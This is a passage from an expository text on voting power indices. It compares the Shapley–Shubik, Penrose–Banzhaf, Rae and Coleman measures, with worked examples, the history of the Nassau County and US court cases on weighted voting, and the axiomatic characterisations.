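In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) compared the Shapley–Shubik index with four other formal definitions of power. He described the index as a participant's chance of being "the last added member of a minimal winning coalition". He assumed that this position is attractive because the last member to join can control how the winners divide their gains.

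Riker's description is correct when everyone has one vote. If q votes are needed, the pivot is the player in the qth place, as in his definition. The coalition at that point has exactly q members and would lose if any one of them left, so it is minimal.

It is not correct for weighted games in general. In the running example, when the players arrive in the order A, C, B, D, the pivot B completes ABC, which is not minimal because C isn't critical in it.

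The coalition that the pivot completes is minimal in only 10 of the 24 orderings. It is AB in 4 of these and ACD in the other 6. In the remaining 14 orderings, the pivot completes ABC, ABD or ABCD. Counting only the 10 orderings that fit Riker's description would give A 4 pivots and B, C and D 2 each. B would then have the same power as C or D, although the Shapley–Shubik index gives B three times as much power as either.

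The mistake may have come from Shapley and Shubik themselves, since one of their footnotes reads "More generally, a minimal winning coalition." Their index does not depend on it. Riker's description would be accurate if it said that the index measures a player's chance of being the last to join a coalition that has just become winning.

Riker's other main observation about the index also holds for weighted games. Every ordering has exactly one pivot, so the members' power always adds up to one. If one member loses all power, others must gain it.

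### What the order stands for

Textbooks often explain the index with a story in which players join a coalition one after another. LibreTexts' *Calculating Power* uses this story, and the Mathematics Democracy Institute defends it because people often look at who is already in a coalition before deciding whether to join. That may be true of real coalitions, but the index gives every ordering the same weight, including those in which a player joins people he or she would normally avoid.

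Shapley and Shubik warned that arranging people in all possible orders "is just a convenient conceptual device" (quoted in Felsenthal and Machover 2000, *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*). Felsenthal and Machover go further, arguing that no story about orderings convincingly models how coalitions form and that only the axioms behind Shapley's value could justify the index.

The order can also rank members by how strongly they support a proposal. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, place the strongest supporter first and assume that if anyone votes yes, everyone with stronger support does too. The pivot's vote then always matches the result. In the order A, C, B, D, where B is the pivot, if B votes yes, so do A and C, and the proposal passes. If B votes no, so does D, and A and C can't pass it alone. Under this interpretation, members don't have to join a coalition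 one by one and can all vote at the same time.

Macmillan's *The Shapley–Shubik Model* similarly interprets the order as a line of voters arranged by the gasoline tax they want. The pivot then depends on the voters' opinions on that issue, and a different issue can change the order. The index averages over all possible orders because it is meant to describe the voting rule without using the members' opinions.

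Kurz and Napel note that Shapley and Shubik mentioned that the index is the same if everyone votes no instead of yes. The pivot is then the first player whose no vote blocks the proposal. In the order A, C, B, D, this is A, who is also the pivot in the reverse order D, B, C, A when everyone votes yes. In general, the player who first blocks a proposal in one order is the player who first secures it in the reverse order, so counting over all orders gives the same totals.

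Mann and Shapley observed in 1960 that mixed votes also give the same result if everyone independently votes yes with the same probability. Kurz and Napel show that if the players vote in a random order, their chances of being the pivot equal the index in every game if and only if the probability of each pattern of votes depends only on how many players vote yes, not on who they are. Votes can therefore be correlated, as when one player's yes makes everyone else more likely to vote yes, but the correlation must be the same for every pair of players.

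Alliances change the result. Suppose A and B in the running example always vote the same way, decided by a single coin toss, while C and D each toss their own coin. If the four vote in a random order, their chances of being the pivot are 15/24, 7/24, 1/24 and 1/24, compared with 14/24, 6/24, 2/24 and 2/24 under the index. The alliance halves the chances of C and D, even though the voting rule is the same.

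## Banzhaf, Rae and Coleman count critical votes, 1965–1971

In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court ruled that electoral districts must, as far as possible, give each person's vote the same worth. Many county boards in New York State fell far short of this, because every town had one member regardless of its size. Some counties didn't want to merge small towns into larger districts, so they proposed to keep one member per town and give members from larger towns more votes.

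John F. Banzhaf III, an American lawyer, attacked this solution in his 1965 article "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". He argued that a legislator's power is the number of voting combinations in which he can determine the outcome, not the number of votes he casts. A voting combination is the same as a division, so Banzhaf, like Penrose, was counting the divisions in which a voter is decisive.

In 1965 Banzhaf wrote that he was making no assumptions about how likely any combination was. But he could not justify counting them equally without such an assumption, because a member might be critical in many combinations that hardly ever occur. Felsenthal and Machover report that he supplied one in 1966, when he called all combinations "equally possible" and concluded that an objective measure must treat them as equally significant.

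By 1968, in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf was describing the combinations as "equally likely" and defining a voter's power as the fraction of them in which that voter can change the result. Taken literally, this is the measure Penrose published in 1952.

In his 1968 article on the Electoral College, Banzhaf used a computer to count the arrangements of electoral votes in which each state could change the winner, and combined this with a citizen's chance of deciding the result within the state. He found that a New Yorker's vote was 3.312 times as powerful as that of someone in another part of the country. The National Grange, which represented farmers in the less populous states, had defended the Electoral College because it believed the system favoured its members, but Banzhaf's figures indicated that the system put them at a disadvantage.

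Banzhaf expected critics to call the method too theoretical, and replied that it measures only the inequalities that the rules create. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little influence, but that is because of how the neighbours choose to vote, and changing the weights would not be a proper remedy. He also defended basing the measure on the few combinations in which one vote matters, comparing this to measuring a rope's strength at its breaking point.

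### Three numbers from one count

Banzhaf mostly wanted to compare one voter's power with another's, and for that the bare count is enough. Later authors have attached his name to three different quantities. If s is a player's swing count in a game with n players, they are:

- the swing count s itself, also known as the Banzhaf score
- the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, s/2^(n−1), which is the player's chance of being critical when everyone else votes at random
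- the Banzhaf index, which is s divided by the sum of all players' swing counts

In the running example, [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], the measure's denominator is 8 and the index's is 10.

| Player | Swing count | Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5/8 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 3/8 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 1/8 | 0.1 |
| D | 1 | 1/8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | 10/8 | 1 |

The measures add up to more than 1 because several players can be critical at once. The index values always add up to 1, so they look like shares of a fixed amount of power, and this has led to errors when people compare voting rules. Banzhaf did not propose the index. Felsenthal and Machover credit it to his followers but don't know who used it first.

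The same work can use both denominators. Walther (1976), in *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*, considered the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] and counted critical votes in both directions, which gave 10, 6, 6 and 2. She divided by their total of 24 to get the index, so the first player has 5/12. But when she interpreted the "Banzhaf value" as a probability, she divided by the 16 possible outcomes, which gives the same player 5/8.

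A's probability of being critical is also 5/8 in the running example, where its index is 1/2. The largest player has a smaller share of the swings in Walther's game because the third player has three swings there instead of one.

### The Nassau County board

Textbooks usually illustrate Banzhaf's argument with the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, on Long Island, which they write as [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1]. The town of Hempstead had two supervisors with 9 votes each. North Hempstead had 7 votes, Oyster Bay 3, and Glen Cove and Long Beach 1 each.

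Any two of the three largest members can pass a measure, since even 9 and 7 make 16. One of them with all three smaller members has at most 14 votes, so the smaller members are never critical. Each of the larger members is critical when exactly one of the other two votes yes, whatever the smaller members do, so each has 2 × 8 = 16 swings. The index is 1/3 for each of the three largest members and 0 for the rest.

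The board probably did not work this way. Other accounts give the rule in 1964 as [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2], which also leaves three members powerless, including North Hempstead with 21 votes. In both versions Hempstead's supervisors together have a majority of the votes, with 18 out of 30 or 62 out of 115. But in *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals put their share at 49.6 percent and quoted a charter provision that no town could cast more than half of the total vote.

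Sixty-two votes are 49.6 percent of 125, not of 115. The likeliest explanation is that the county first allotted votes by population, then cut Hempstead's to half of the total or just below, without reducing the number needed to pass a measure. In that case a majority in 1964 was 63 votes, not 58. If the county had done the same under the older weights, starting with 24 votes for Hempstead out of 36, a measure would have needed 19 votes instead of 16. The difference is large:

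| Member | Votes | Swings if 16 are needed | Swings if 19 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, first supervisor | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Hempstead, second supervisor | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| North Hempstead | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Oyster Bay | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Glen Cove | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long Beach | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the higher quota, no member is a dummy, and Oyster Bay's 3 votes are as useful as North Hempstead's 7. Every member also has some swings under the 1964 weights with a quota of 63. So the textbook example correctly shows that votes can be worthless, but it probably doesn't accurately describe Nassau County.

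### How the courts used the count

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, adopted Banzhaf's standard in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), two years after his first article. The case concerned plans for Washington and Saratoga counties that gave supervisors roughly one vote for every 279 or 600 residents. Banzhaf had filed a brief, and the majority accepted some of his arguments. It ruled that a member's chance of casting the decisive vote, not the number of votes he holds, must match the population he represents. Under simple majority rule, a member who cast 60 percent of the votes on behalf of 60 percent of the people would have all the power, so such a plan would be invalid.

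The judges held that nobody could tell whether either plan passed this test without a computer analysis, and that a county wanting weighted voting had to provide one. Judge Breitel dissented because the challengers had not shown that the plans were unfair. He thought the burden of proof should stay with them and that counties should have room to experiment.

The court's standard would give a town with four times another's population four times the power on the board. Under Banzhaf's assumptions, however, equality between citizens follows Penrose's square-root rule, which would give the larger town only twice the power. According to Felsenthal and Machover, Banzhaf in effect proved this rule in 1966 but did not state it.

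Counties now used Banzhaf's count to design weighted voting systems, although he had used it to argue against them. They could adjust the weights and the quota until each member's share of the swings was close to their town's share of the population. By 1976 at least 22 of the 57 counties outside New York City had weighted boards, according to Walther.

Nassau County put the idea into law in 1972. The law, as quoted in the Second Circuit's *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board* (1984), measured a supervisor's power "by the mathematical possibility of his casting a decisive vote". The new rule was [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2], with Oyster Bay now in third place. With a simple majority of 66 votes, the three smallest members would have been dummies. Raising the quota to 71 changed the swing counts to 15, 15, 11, 7, 3 and 3.

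The county's percentages of "voting power" are shares of the 54 swings. The New York Supreme Court's *Franklin v. Krause* (1972) lists 20.4 percent for Oyster Bay (11/54) and 13.0 percent for North Hempstead (7/54). The 54.6 percent listed for Hempstead seems to be a slip, because 30/54 is 55.6 percent.

The 1970 decision in the Nassau litigation went against the county because Hempstead had most of the people but couldn't cast most of the votes. This is the opposite of the account in some lecture notes, which present the litigation as Banzhaf's fight for the small towns. The 1972 law did not fix the problem, because Hempstead had 70 votes and needed 71. If the old quota was 63, the new rule had the same winning coalitions as the one the court had rejected. The New York Court of Appeals nevertheless upheld the law in *Franklin v. Krause* (1973), on the grounds that the standard for local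 government had become less strict.

The US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal the next year, and the Second Circuit relied on that dismissal when it let a revised plan stand in 1984. The revised plan had a quota of 65 and weights of 30, 28, 22, 15, 7 and 6, with swing counts of 15, 13, 11, 9, 3 and 1. Long Beach had one more vote than Glen Cove but three times as many swings. The county treated Hempstead's two supervisors as separate players and added their shares of the swings, which gave the town 53.85 percent. If the two supervisors always voted together, Hempstead would have 70 percent of the swings and Glen Cove would be a dummy.

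The Supreme Court was less receptive than the New York courts. In *Whitcomb v. Chavis*, a 1971 case from Indiana, voters challenged districts that each elected several legislators. According to FindLaw's summary, they argued that voting power should be judged by a voter's ability to break a tie, and that residents of these large districts therefore had too much power. The Court replied that this approach was theoretical and ignored party, race and past voting.

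The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the objection in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). The board had three citywide members with two votes each and five borough presidents with one vote each, although the boroughs differed widely in population. This time the city relied on the Banzhaf index, because it made the inequality between voters look smaller. The index gave a maximum deviation from equality of 30.8 percent on matters other than the budget, while the Court's calculation from population gave 78 percent. The Court rejected the index and ruled the board unconstitutional.

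In 1967 the New York judges accepted the method because it measured a legislator's theoretical power, and they considered actual influence irrelevant. The Supreme Court later objected to the method because it measured theoretical power rather than actual influence.

The *Morris* opinion also wrongly gives 552 as the number of voting combinations in which a member can affect the outcome. Eight members can vote yes or no in only 256 ways. The 552 is the sum of all the members' critical votes, so a combination with three critical members counts three times. A borough president is critical in 48 of the 256 combinations and a citywide member in 104, so their chances of being critical are 18.75 and 40.6 percent. The opinion's figures of 8.7 and 18.8 percent are their shares of the 552 critical votes.

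### Rae's index of agreement

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae analysed voting rules from the point of view of a single committee member, whom he called "Ego". Ego can be disappointed by supporting a proposal that fails or opposing one that passes. Rae looked for the rule that makes disappointment least likely, which is also the rule under which Ego is most likely to agree with the outcome.

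Rae considered only committees in which everyone has one vote. He treated all divisions as equally likely, except that he excluded the one in which everybody votes no, because some member must have made the proposal.

The exclusion makes little difference. When everyone votes no the proposal fails, so every member agrees with the outcome. Leaving this division out removes one agreement from each member's count and one division from the total. By Penrose's identity, a player with s swings agrees with the outcome in 2^(n−1) + s of the 2^n divisions, so Rae's probability is

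(2^(n−1) + s − 1)/(2^n − 1).

For a given number of players, how often Ego agrees with the outcome depends only on Ego's swing count and rises with it. In a committee of five, Ego agrees with the outcome in 21 of Rae's 31 divisions if a proposal needs three votes to pass, in 19 if it needs four, and in 16 if it needs all five. Simple majority gives the most agreement because it makes each member critical most often.

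The same formula extends to weighted games. In the running example it gives A 12/15, B 10/15, and C and D 8/15 each. If the excluded division is counted, the figures are 13/16, 11/16 and 9/16. A dummy in a four-player game gets 7/15, slightly less than one half, because the dummy agrees with the outcome in the excluded division. Rae does not seem to have known of Banzhaf's work.

### Coleman's three powers

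The sociologist James S. Coleman published a third version in 1971, also apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's work. He was interested in how members control what a body does, and he thought the Shapley–Shubik index suited only the question of how they divide a prize. He defined one measure for the body as a whole and two for its members.

The power of a collectivity to act is the share of all coalitions that win. The running example has 5 winning coalitions out of 16, so its power to act is 5/16. This is also the probability that a proposal passes if everyone votes at random.

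A member's power to prevent action is the member's swing count divided by the number of winning coalitions. It measures how often the member could, by switching to no, stop a proposal that has enough support to pass. B can do so in three of the five winning coalitions.

The power to initiate action is a member's swing count divided by the number of losing coalitions. It measures how often the member could make a failing proposal pass by switching to yes. There are 11 losing coalitions, and B can turn three of them (A, AC and AD) into winning ones. The same three swings give B a power to prevent of 3/5 and a power to initiate of 3/11, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

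| Player | Power to prevent action | Power to initiate action | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5/11 | 5/8 |
| B | 3/5 | 3/11 | 3/8 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/11 | 1/8 |
| D | 1/5 | 1/11 | 1/8 |

A's power to prevent is 1 because A is a vetoer. Only a passer, who can win alone, has a power to initiate of 1. Both powers are 1 for a dictator.

The last column, the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures, is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Let ω be the number of winning coalitions. For a player with s > 0 swings, the reciprocals of Coleman's two measures are ω/s and (2^n − ω)/s. They add up to 2^n/s, so their average is 2^(n−1)/s. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of that average, s/2^(n−1). For a dummy, all three measures are 0.

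An ordinary weighted average gives the same result. It weights the power to prevent by the chance that a proposal passes, and the power to initiate by the chance that it fails. For B this is 3/5 × 5/16 + 3/11 × 11/16 = 3/8. Coleman never took this step, which puzzles Felsenthal and Machover.

Other authors rescaled Coleman's two measures so that the members' values add up to 1. This cancelled the number of winning or losing coalitions and left only each member's share of the swings, so both measures became the Banzhaf index (0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in the running example). The result encouraged the belief that Coleman had only repeated Banzhaf's work. But rescaling removes the information that A can block every proposal but can turn fewer than half of the failing ones into passing ones.

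The Penrose–Banzhaf measure also loses some of this information. Suppose a proposal needs the votes of all four members of a body. Each member is critical only in the coalition of all four, so each has a measure of 1/8 and an index of 1/4. If any one member can instead pass a proposal alone, each is critical only when acting alone, and both figures stay the same. Yet the body's power to act rises from 1/16 to 15/16. Under unanimity each member has a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/15, and under the other rule these values are reversed. Together, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the body's power to act determine both of Coleman's measures for each member.

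Nassau County's 1972 rule had a similar drawback that the county's percentages did not show. Raising the quota from a simple majority of 66 votes to 71 gave the three smallest members some power, but it also cut the number of winning coalitions from 32 to 25 out of 64. The power that Glen Cove and Long Beach gained was more useful for blocking proposals than for passing them, since each could defeat 3 of the 25 winning coalitions by leaving and turn 3 of the 39 losing ones into winners by joining.

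## The mathematics of swings: identities, probabilities, axioms and computation

Penrose, Banzhaf, Rae and Coleman each counted critical votes for his own purposes. In the 1970s, game theorists began to study the count itself. Shapley (1977), in *A Comparison of Power Indices and a Nonsymmetric Generalization*, compared the Banzhaf–Coleman approach with the index he had devised with Shubik. Two years later, he and Pradeep Dubey published *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, which made "swing" a standard term. They derived the measure from axioms and studied how it behaves in games with many small voters. They also described formally equivalent theories in fields as different as sociology and electrical engineering, hoping to help others avoid duplicating work.

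### The swing identity

Słomczyński and Życzkowski's version of Penrose's identity finds a player's swings by counting winning coalitions. If ω coalitions win and ω_i of them contain i, the swing count is

s_i = 2ω_i − ω.

Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, note that this difference divided by 2^(n−1) is called the Dahlingham index. It is the same as the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

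Since 2ω_i is even, s_i is odd when ω is odd and even when ω is even. The players' swing counts are therefore either all odd or all even. The running example [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] has five winning coalitions, and its counts are 5, 3, 1 and 1. This helps when checking hand calculations, because a list that mixes odd and even counts must contain a mistake. A dummy has zero swings, and zero is even, so a game with an odd number of winning coalitions has no dummies. Nassau County's 1972 rule had 25 winning coalitions, so every supervisor was critical in at least one coalition.

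Adding the identity over all players shows that a winning coalition with s members contributes s − (n − s), the number of members minus the number of outsiders, to the total number of swings. In the running example, the five winning coalitions contribute 0, 2, 2, 2 and 4, for a total of 10. The total is therefore largest when every coalition with more than half the players wins and every coalition with less than half loses. Rae's result for committees, that simple majority makes members critical most often, therefore holds for the total number of swings in any simple game.

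The identity also shows how the swing counts change if a minimal winning coalition becomes losing and nothing else changes. Then ω falls by 1, and ω_i falls by 1 only for members of that coalition, so each member loses one swing and each outsider gains one. If AB becomes losing in the running example, the swing counts change from 5, 3, 1 and 1 to 4, 2, 2 and 2.

### When voters lean towards yes or no

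Suppose every player except i votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. The coin toss behind the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the case p = 1/2. Player i is critical through a particular swing of size s if the other s − 1 members vote yes and the n − s outsiders vote no, which happens with probability p^(s−1)(1 − p)^(n−s).

B's swings are AB, ABC and ABD, so B's chance of being critical is

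p(1 − p)² + 2p²(1 − p) = p − p³.

The same calculation for the other players gives these polynomials:

| Player | Chance of being critical | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Average over all p from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p + p² − p³ | 0.109 | 0.625 | 0.981 | 7/12 |
| B | p − p³ | 0.099 | 0.375 | 0.171 | 3/12 |
| C | p² − p³ | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.081 | 1/12 |
| D | p² − p³ | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.081 | 1/12 |

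When nearly everyone votes no, A and B are almost equally powerful, because each is critical mainly when the other votes yes. When nearly everyone votes yes, only A's vote is likely to matter, since A can block the proposal alone.

The column for p = 0.5 is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. The last column is the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the average of each player's polynomial over p from 0 to 1. The average of p^k is 1/(k + 1), so A's index is 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12. If the players arrive at random times between 0 and 1, as in the calculation for Congress, and i arrives at time p, then each other player has already arrived with probability p, so i's polynomial is the chance that i is the pivot. All arrival times are equally likely, so i's overall chance of being the pivot is the average of the polynomial. For a single swing of size s, this average is the factorial weight (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!.

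The game theorist Guillermo Owen gave each player a separate probability. If these are a, b, c and d in the running example, a proposal passes with probability

ab + acd − abcd.

Owen called this function the multilinear extension of the game, because each variable appears only to the first power. Its derivative with respect to a is b + cd − bcd, which is A's chance of being critical. If all four probabilities equal p, the chance of passing becomes p² + p³ − p⁴, which engineers would read as the reliability of a four-component system. The derivative of this formula, 2p + 3p² − 4p³, is the sum of the four players' polynomials. Its average over p from 0 to 1 is the chance of passing at p = 1 minus the chance at p = 0, which is 1. This is another proof that the Shapley–Shubik index adds up to one.

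In 1977 Philip Straffin linked each of the two calculations to an assumption about voters. As Shenoy (1982) recounts in *The Banzhaf Power Index for Political Games*, Straffin asked how likely one voter's choice is to change the outcome. Under independence, each voter's probability of voting yes is drawn separately and uniformly from 0 to 1. Each voter therefore votes yes half the time on average, and the answer is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Under homogeneity, all voters share a single probability, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the answer is the Shapley–Shubik index.

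Homogeneous voters decide separately once p is fixed, but because they share p, two of them agree two-thirds of the time, while two independent voters agree half the time. Homogeneity also makes close votes rarer in large bodies. In a committee of 101 members with one vote each, the 100 members other than a given voter are equally likely to cast any number of yes votes from 0 to 100, so they split evenly with probability 1/101, or about 0.01. Under independence the probability is about 0.08.

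In a weighted game, a player with more weight is at least as likely to be critical as a player with less, whatever the value of p. The two indices therefore rank the players in the same order. Napel cites an example of Straffin's, not a weighted game, in which they disagree. A proposal there needs the approval of two committees:

- The first has four members with one vote each, and two yes votes are enough.
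- The second has a chair with two votes and three ordinary members with one each, and three votes are needed.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 12/64 for a member of the first committee and 11/64 for an ordinary member of the second. The Shapley–Shubik index reverses the order, giving them 0.093 and 0.105 respectively. A member of the first committee is critical there when exactly one of three colleagues votes yes, which is more likely when yes votes are rare. The polynomials cross at p = 0.57, below which members of the first committee are more likely to be critical than ordinary members of the second.

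Probabilities can also depend on the voters' opinions. Shapley's 1977 paper developed a version of the Shapley–Shubik index that allows for ideological differences, an idea first proposed by Owen, and Shenoy developed a similar version of the Banzhaf measure. In one of Shenoy's examples, a left extremist, a centrist and a right extremist decide by simple majority. Each issue favours the left or the right with equal probability. The two extremists always vote on opposite sides, so the centrist is always critical, while each extremist is critical only half the time. If all three were in the centre, each would be critical half the time, as under the ordinary measure.

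### Weber's general form

Weber's *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (1979) covers both indices with one formula. In his model, a coalition forms among the players other than i and at some point invites i to join. Let P(T) be the probability that coalition T makes the invitation. These probabilities add up to 1, and i's power is the sum of P(T) over every T that loses without i and wins with i.

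Weber proved that a measure of one player's power must have this form if it meets two conditions. It must lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for a dummy and 1 for a dictator. It must also be a sum in which each coalition contributes one fixed amount if it wins and another if it loses, regardless of which other coalitions win.

In the running example, B can join eight coalitions, including the empty one, and is critical after joining A, AC or AD. Any measure of Weber's kind therefore gives B the value P(A) + P(AC) + P(AD). The Penrose–Banzhaf measure assigns each of the eight coalitions a probability of 1/8, so B's value is 3/8. The Shapley–Shubik index assigns 1/4 each to the empty coalition and ACD and 1/12 to each of the other six, so B's value is 3/12.

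To compare players, it makes sense to use the same probabilities for all of them and to require that these probabilities fit games of every size. Weber reports that the measures meeting both conditions, called semivalues, are all averages of the polynomials over p under some fixed distribution. A uniform distribution gives the Shapley–Shubik index, and one concentrated on p = 1/2 gives the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

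He interpreted p as the player's position in a queue. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, each player considers every position equally likely. Under the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, every player expects to be in the middle, which cannot be true of all of them. The Shapley–Shubik index is the only semivalue for which the players' values add up to one in every game. In the committee of 101, the members' Penrose–Banzhaf measures add up to about 8.

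Weber therefore objected to dividing each player's measure by the total to get the Banzhaf index, since this combines the incompatible expectations of different people. He illustrated the problem using a game with a quota of 55 out of 100 votes. Three large players have about 40, 30 and 20 votes, and a huge number of tiny players share the other 10. The table gives the values that the large players approach as the number of tiny players grows.

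| Weight of the largest player | Banzhaf index of the three large players | Penrose–Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|
| just under 40 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| exactly 40 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 |
| just over 40 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

At exactly 40, the two smaller large players and half of the tiny players together have 55 votes. When those two large players vote yes and the largest votes no, the tiny players' random votes decide the outcome. Each tiny player has little power, but the combined measure of k of them grows roughly as √k, so as k increases they come to hold almost the whole total. The largest player can then gain by giving up a little weight.

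Weber concluded that only the Shapley–Shubik index is suitable for weighted voting. But the collapse to zero comes from rescaling and does not occur in the last column. The largest player's value in that column still jumps from 1/2 to 3/4, while the Shapley–Shubik index changes gradually. At exactly 40 votes, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the large players 3/8, 1/4 and 1/4.

### The claim of uniqueness and Dubey's repair

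Shapley proved in 1953 that his value is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The players' values add up to what they can all earn together (efficiency), players with the same role get the same value (symmetry), and a player who never contributes anything gets zero (the null player axiom). If two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of the player's values in the two (additivity). Shapley and Shubik relied on this proof when they claimed that any other way of assigning power would be inconsistent.

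The proof does not carry over to voting. If v and w are simple games, the coalition of all players is worth 2 in v + w, so v + w is not a simple game. Additivity therefore never applies within the class of simple games, and many indices satisfy the other three axioms. The Banzhaf index does, because its values add up to one, it treats players with the same role equally, and it gives dummies nothing.

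In 1975 Dubey replaced additivity with an axiom that stays within simple games, now known as transfer. From two rules v and w, one can make a rule under which a coalition wins if it wins in v or in w, and another under which it must win in both. Transfer requires that

power in (v or w) + power in (v and w) = power in v + power in w

for every player. With the other three axioms, this leaves only the Shapley–Shubik index.

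The running example illustrates the proof. A coalition wins there if it contains AB or ACD. Let v be the rule that requires the consent of A and B, and w the rule that requires the consent of A, C and D. Then "v or w" is the running example, and "v and w" requires the consent of all four players. Under v, w and "v and w", the players whose consent is required must have equal shares by symmetry, and everyone else gets zero.

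| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B must agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C and D must agree | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All four must agree | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First row + second row − third row | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The last row is the Shapley–Shubik index. Every simple game can be broken down into its minimal winning coalitions in this way, though a game with many of them takes more steps. The Banzhaf index has the same values in the first three rows, so if it satisfied transfer, it would also give A 7/12. It violates the axiom because it gives A 1/2.

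Dubey and Shapley found a matching set of axioms for the Penrose–Banzhaf measure in 1979. They kept symmetry, the null player axiom and transfer, and changed only the required sum of the values, from one to the total number of swings divided by 2^(n−1). If a rule requires the consent of two players, each of them then gets 1/2. With three such players each gets 1/4, and with four each gets 1/8. The same addition gives player A a value of 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 5/8.

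This is a weak argument for the measure, because the required total already contains the swing count. Napel calls the condition "admittedly artificial". A more natural condition is that, when voting has two stages, as in Penrose's assembly, a citizen's power equals the citizen's power over a delegate multiplied by the delegate's power in the assembly. Together with transfer and a ban on negative power, this product condition singles out the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. The Shapley–Shubik index does not satisfy the product condition. Suppose two delegates must agree, and one of them votes yes only if both of two citizens do. The index gives each citizen 1/2 of the power over the delegate and gives the delegate 1/2 of the power in the assembly, so the product is 1/4. But the two citizens and the other delegate must all agree, so in the combined game the index gives each of them 1/3.

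### Objections to the transfer axiom

The reason for requiring a measure of power to satisfy transfer is easier to see in an equivalent version of the axiom, which says that when a given set of coalitions changes from losing to winning, the change in each player's power is the same whatever the rule was before. Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, summarise this as the change in power depending only on the change in the game.

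If AB stops winning in the running example, A's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 7/12 to 6/12. If AB stops winning under the rule that requires only A and B to agree, A's index falls by the same amount, from 6/12 to 5/12. A's Banzhaf index falls by 0.1 in the first case and 0.125 in the second, because the total number of swings is different. Someone who thinks of power as a share of a whole might well accept that difference. Weber's theorem adds to the doubt about the transfer axiom, since any fixed tally of winning and losing coalitions satisfies it. Accepting the axiom therefore comes close to assuming from the start that power is a weighted count of swings.

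In *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2001) kept the symmetry axiom and replaced the other earlier axioms with ones they considered more transparent as statements about collective decisions. They restated the transfer axiom and also offered a weaker alternative to it. Their proofs cover games in which two disjoint coalitions cannot both win. Their characterisations of the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices differ in only one axiom.

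For the Shapley–Shubik index, that axiom requires that when a minimal winning coalition is removed from the list of winning coalitions, its members' total loss of power equals the outsiders' total gain. If ACD stops winning in the running example, A, C and D each lose 1/12 of the power and B gains 3/12, as required. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure violates the axiom, because A, C and D each lose one swing, worth 1/8, while B gains only one. Einy and Haimanko point out that the axiom is nearly as strong as efficiency, because it implies that total power is the same in every game.

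An axiom weaker than efficiency requires only that if a change of rules gives one player more power, it gives at least one other player less, no matter who loses or how much. Together with transfer, symmetry and the null player axiom, it leaves only the Shapley–Shubik index and its multiples. A slightly stronger null player axiom, which also fixes a dictator's power at 1, rules out the multiples.

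The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails even this mild test. If the running example required all 7 votes, each player would have a measure of 1/8. Lowering the quota to 5 raises A to 5/8 and B to 3/8 and leaves C and D at 1/8, so two players gain and nobody loses. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, C and D fall from 1/4 to 1/12. The choice between the indices therefore depends largely on whether power means the ability to affect decisions, which a player can gain without anyone else losing it, or a share of a fixed prize, which can grow only if someone else's share shrinks.

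Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, showed that uniqueness can be proved with a weaker form of the transfer axiom than Dubey used. Every rule has a dual, in which a coalition wins if it can block a proposal under the original rule. The dual of the running example is [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], because any 3 of the 7 votes can stop a proposal. If a player's power must be the same in a game and its dual, transfer is needed only for games without a vetoer. This is because a vetoer becomes a passer in the dual, so the dual of a game with a vetoer has no vetoer unless the game has a dictator. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure also satisfies the new condition, so the condition does not distinguish between the two indices.

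### Counting swings without listing coalitions

The most direct way to count swings is to check every coalition. Napel suggests counting from 0 to 2^n − 1 in binary and reading each digit as the presence or absence of one player. This works for small voting bodies, but each extra player doubles the number of coalitions.

In a weighted game it is enough to know how many coalitions have each total weight. Mann and Shapley's 1962 calculation for the Electoral College used a generating function for this. To find B's swings, write a factor of 1 + x^w for each other player with weight w and multiply out:

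(1 + x³)(1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x² + x³ + 2x⁴ + x⁵.

The coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions of A, C and D whose total weight equals the exponent. B has 2 votes and the quota is 5, so B is critical when the other members have 3 or 4 votes in total. The coefficients of x³ and x⁴ are 1 and 2, so B has 3 swings.

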